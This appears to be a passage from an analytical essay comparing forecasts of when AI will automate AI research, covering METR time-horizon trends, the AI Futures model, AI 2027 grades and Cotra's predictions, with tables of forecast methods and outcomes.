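Three months later the forecasts changed again, after METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this assessment implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Either something improbable happened, the model's range was too narrow, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

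The update forecasts a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would rather rely on such systems alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table lists their methods.

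| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
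| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates span well over a year, although the methods share much of their evidence. The earliest date is the least secure. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only simulations that matched METR's estimate, and such simulations are rare and extreme in the original model. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a filter set near the lower end would have kept many slower simulations. When the modellers also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

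Thomas Kwa of METR published a much simpler descendant of the model in February 2026, about two months before Kokotajlo moved the median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa's model has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. The two dates are about four years apart partly because a company could automate its programming long before it automates 99% of its research. Kwa's model also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it was not a response to the November forecasts.

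### Objections to the models

A critic of the December 2025 model objected that the recent speed-up could be temporary, because companies were scaling up RL from a very low base. One of the modellers replied that the assumed doubling time of 5.5 months already allowed for this, since it was slower than the recent trend. In April 2026, the team cut that allowance considerably. By contrast, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that Faisal reports for November, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

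If RL caught up with pretraining and then stopped adding speed, the effect on arrival dates could be small. One forum commenter estimated in 2025 that the catch-up would put progress less than a year ahead of the old trend. If a forecaster instead extends the faster trend for several years, the shift grows with every doubling.

The critic who thought the speed-up might be temporary also pointed out that an AI might be able to do a job years before it can do it affordably. The modeller answered that the definition of the Automated Coder includes efficiency. If an expensive system had the required abilities in 2031 but an affordable one didn't follow until 2035, the Automated Coder would count as arriving in 2035. The definition settles which date is being forecast, but a chart of time horizons shows only whether a model can do a task, so the modellers need separate assumptions about cost.

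The most direct challenge is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, or nearly two years at the fast pace. If time horizons in real work grow as fast as METR's, Naam's comparison delays every forecast date by that amount. METR's follow-up work gives some support to this assumption, since it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolated. If that continues,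 the delay will keep growing. Four months is too short to tell whether it will, since it covers only about one doubling on the fast trend.

METR never presented its time horizon measure as a forecast of when AI will replace workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading because its tasks are clean, well specified and easy to score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The time horizon also reflects what a newcomer without background knowledge could do, rather than what an experienced employee could do.

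### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% band from 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which made the forecast look much too low. Opus 4.6 had also at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra therefore raised the guess to more than 100 hours in March.

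If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, Cotra's original January forecast was more accurate than the revised one. The result is at the top of the January range and well below the revised guess of 100 hours. This comparison is provisional because the figure comes from a press report and a new task suite, and stronger models came out in November. METR's fast trend, extended from Opus 4.6, reaches 40 hours in September 2026, while the old trend reaches it in February 2027. The November figure therefore fits the fast trend well enough, though Cotra's revised guess was far above both trends.

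Other forecasts have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. The record time horizon passed eight hours in February 2026, so the eight-hour scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5 but early by about six months.

*AI 2027* also overestimated progress at first. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the upward-bending curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The record 50% time horizon was then about six and a half hours. If the ratio between the two measures was the same as for GPT-5, the best 80% time horizon was about 1.2 hours, less than a third of the forecast.

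Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. The figure also depended on the averaging method, since treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those two intervals by 0.65 moves the period to between the end of 2027 and mid-2029. Dividing by 0.75 moves it to between August 2027 and the end of 2028, so a correction of ten percentage points makes the period end more than half a year earlier.

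The August update put the pace at 70 to 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades compare capabilities, while the latest compares how much AI accelerates research, but readers could easily have taken either as a grade for the whole scenario.

The clearest case of a forecast that was too slow involves models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. A team using data up to April 2026 expected these models' time horizon to exceed seven minutes by 2028 and to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of that range exceeds the 2028 figure. The estimate is rough because Astra was close to the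 limit of what the team's test suite could measure.

| Forecast | Predicted | Observed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario discussed by Greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, progress in 2025 | Pace of 1 | 0.65, later 0.75 | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026, 60% band 15–40 | About 40 hours in November | Somewhat slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too fast so far |
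| Time horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15–40 minutes in 2026 | Too slow |
| AI Futures model, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up | About 1.7 by the modellers' reading of METR | Too slow |

Six cases with overlapping data can't establish whether forecasters are biased, but they show how quickly opinions follow the latest model. GPT-5 made the fast scenario look wrong, and Opus 4.6 made a cautious forecast look badly wrong for a few months. Only Cotra's January band was narrow and near-term enough for a reader to check its width within a year.

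### Whether to act on a wide range

A wide range of forecasts can be enough to make a decision. Suppose preparing for AI that does a month of work takes nine months. Starting from 40 hours, the three doubling times in the first table give probabilities of 59%, 45% and 31% that such AI arrives before the preparations are complete. If the preparations cost a tenth as much as the harm they would prevent, they are worth starting whenever the probability exceeds 10%. All three probabilities do, so the decision is the same for each doubling time, and another year of data that only narrowed the range would not change it.

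The early part of the range also matters when the median is far away. In March 2026, Cotra put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year at 10%. Cotra thought this was much more likely within three to five years, but no longer saw "any solid trend" that ruled out an earlier date. Lifland and colleagues call it urgent to pause or slow development because they expect that companies will not be able to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe in time. That conclusion depends as much on their view of safety as on the date.

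A lopsided range is easy to misread. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. The two are consistent because the most likely date comes before the median in a distribution with a long late tail. A headline that gives only one of them omits information that readers with a different deadline need.

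Wide ranges can also hide the disagreement that produced them. One forecaster might count 167 hours as arrival and use the fast slope, while another counts 1,670 hours and uses the slow one. The first would give an 80% range of 4 to 17 months and the second 20 to 70 months. Averaging their probabilities gives a median of about 19 months, which is outside both forecasters' ranges. More data on the slope would do little to resolve their disagreement, which is mainly about what counts as arrival.

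A range of 2027 to 2070 is also hard to prove wrong. Forecasters can make it more useful by publishing the current level, the slope and the threshold separately, with a range for each, and by adding predictions for the next year. On the fast slope, for example, the time horizon should pass 80 hours around the end of March 2027, and on the slow slope around late June. Shocks could easily move either date by three months, so a single reading won't show which slope is right, but it would change the odds of each long before anyone could check the final date.
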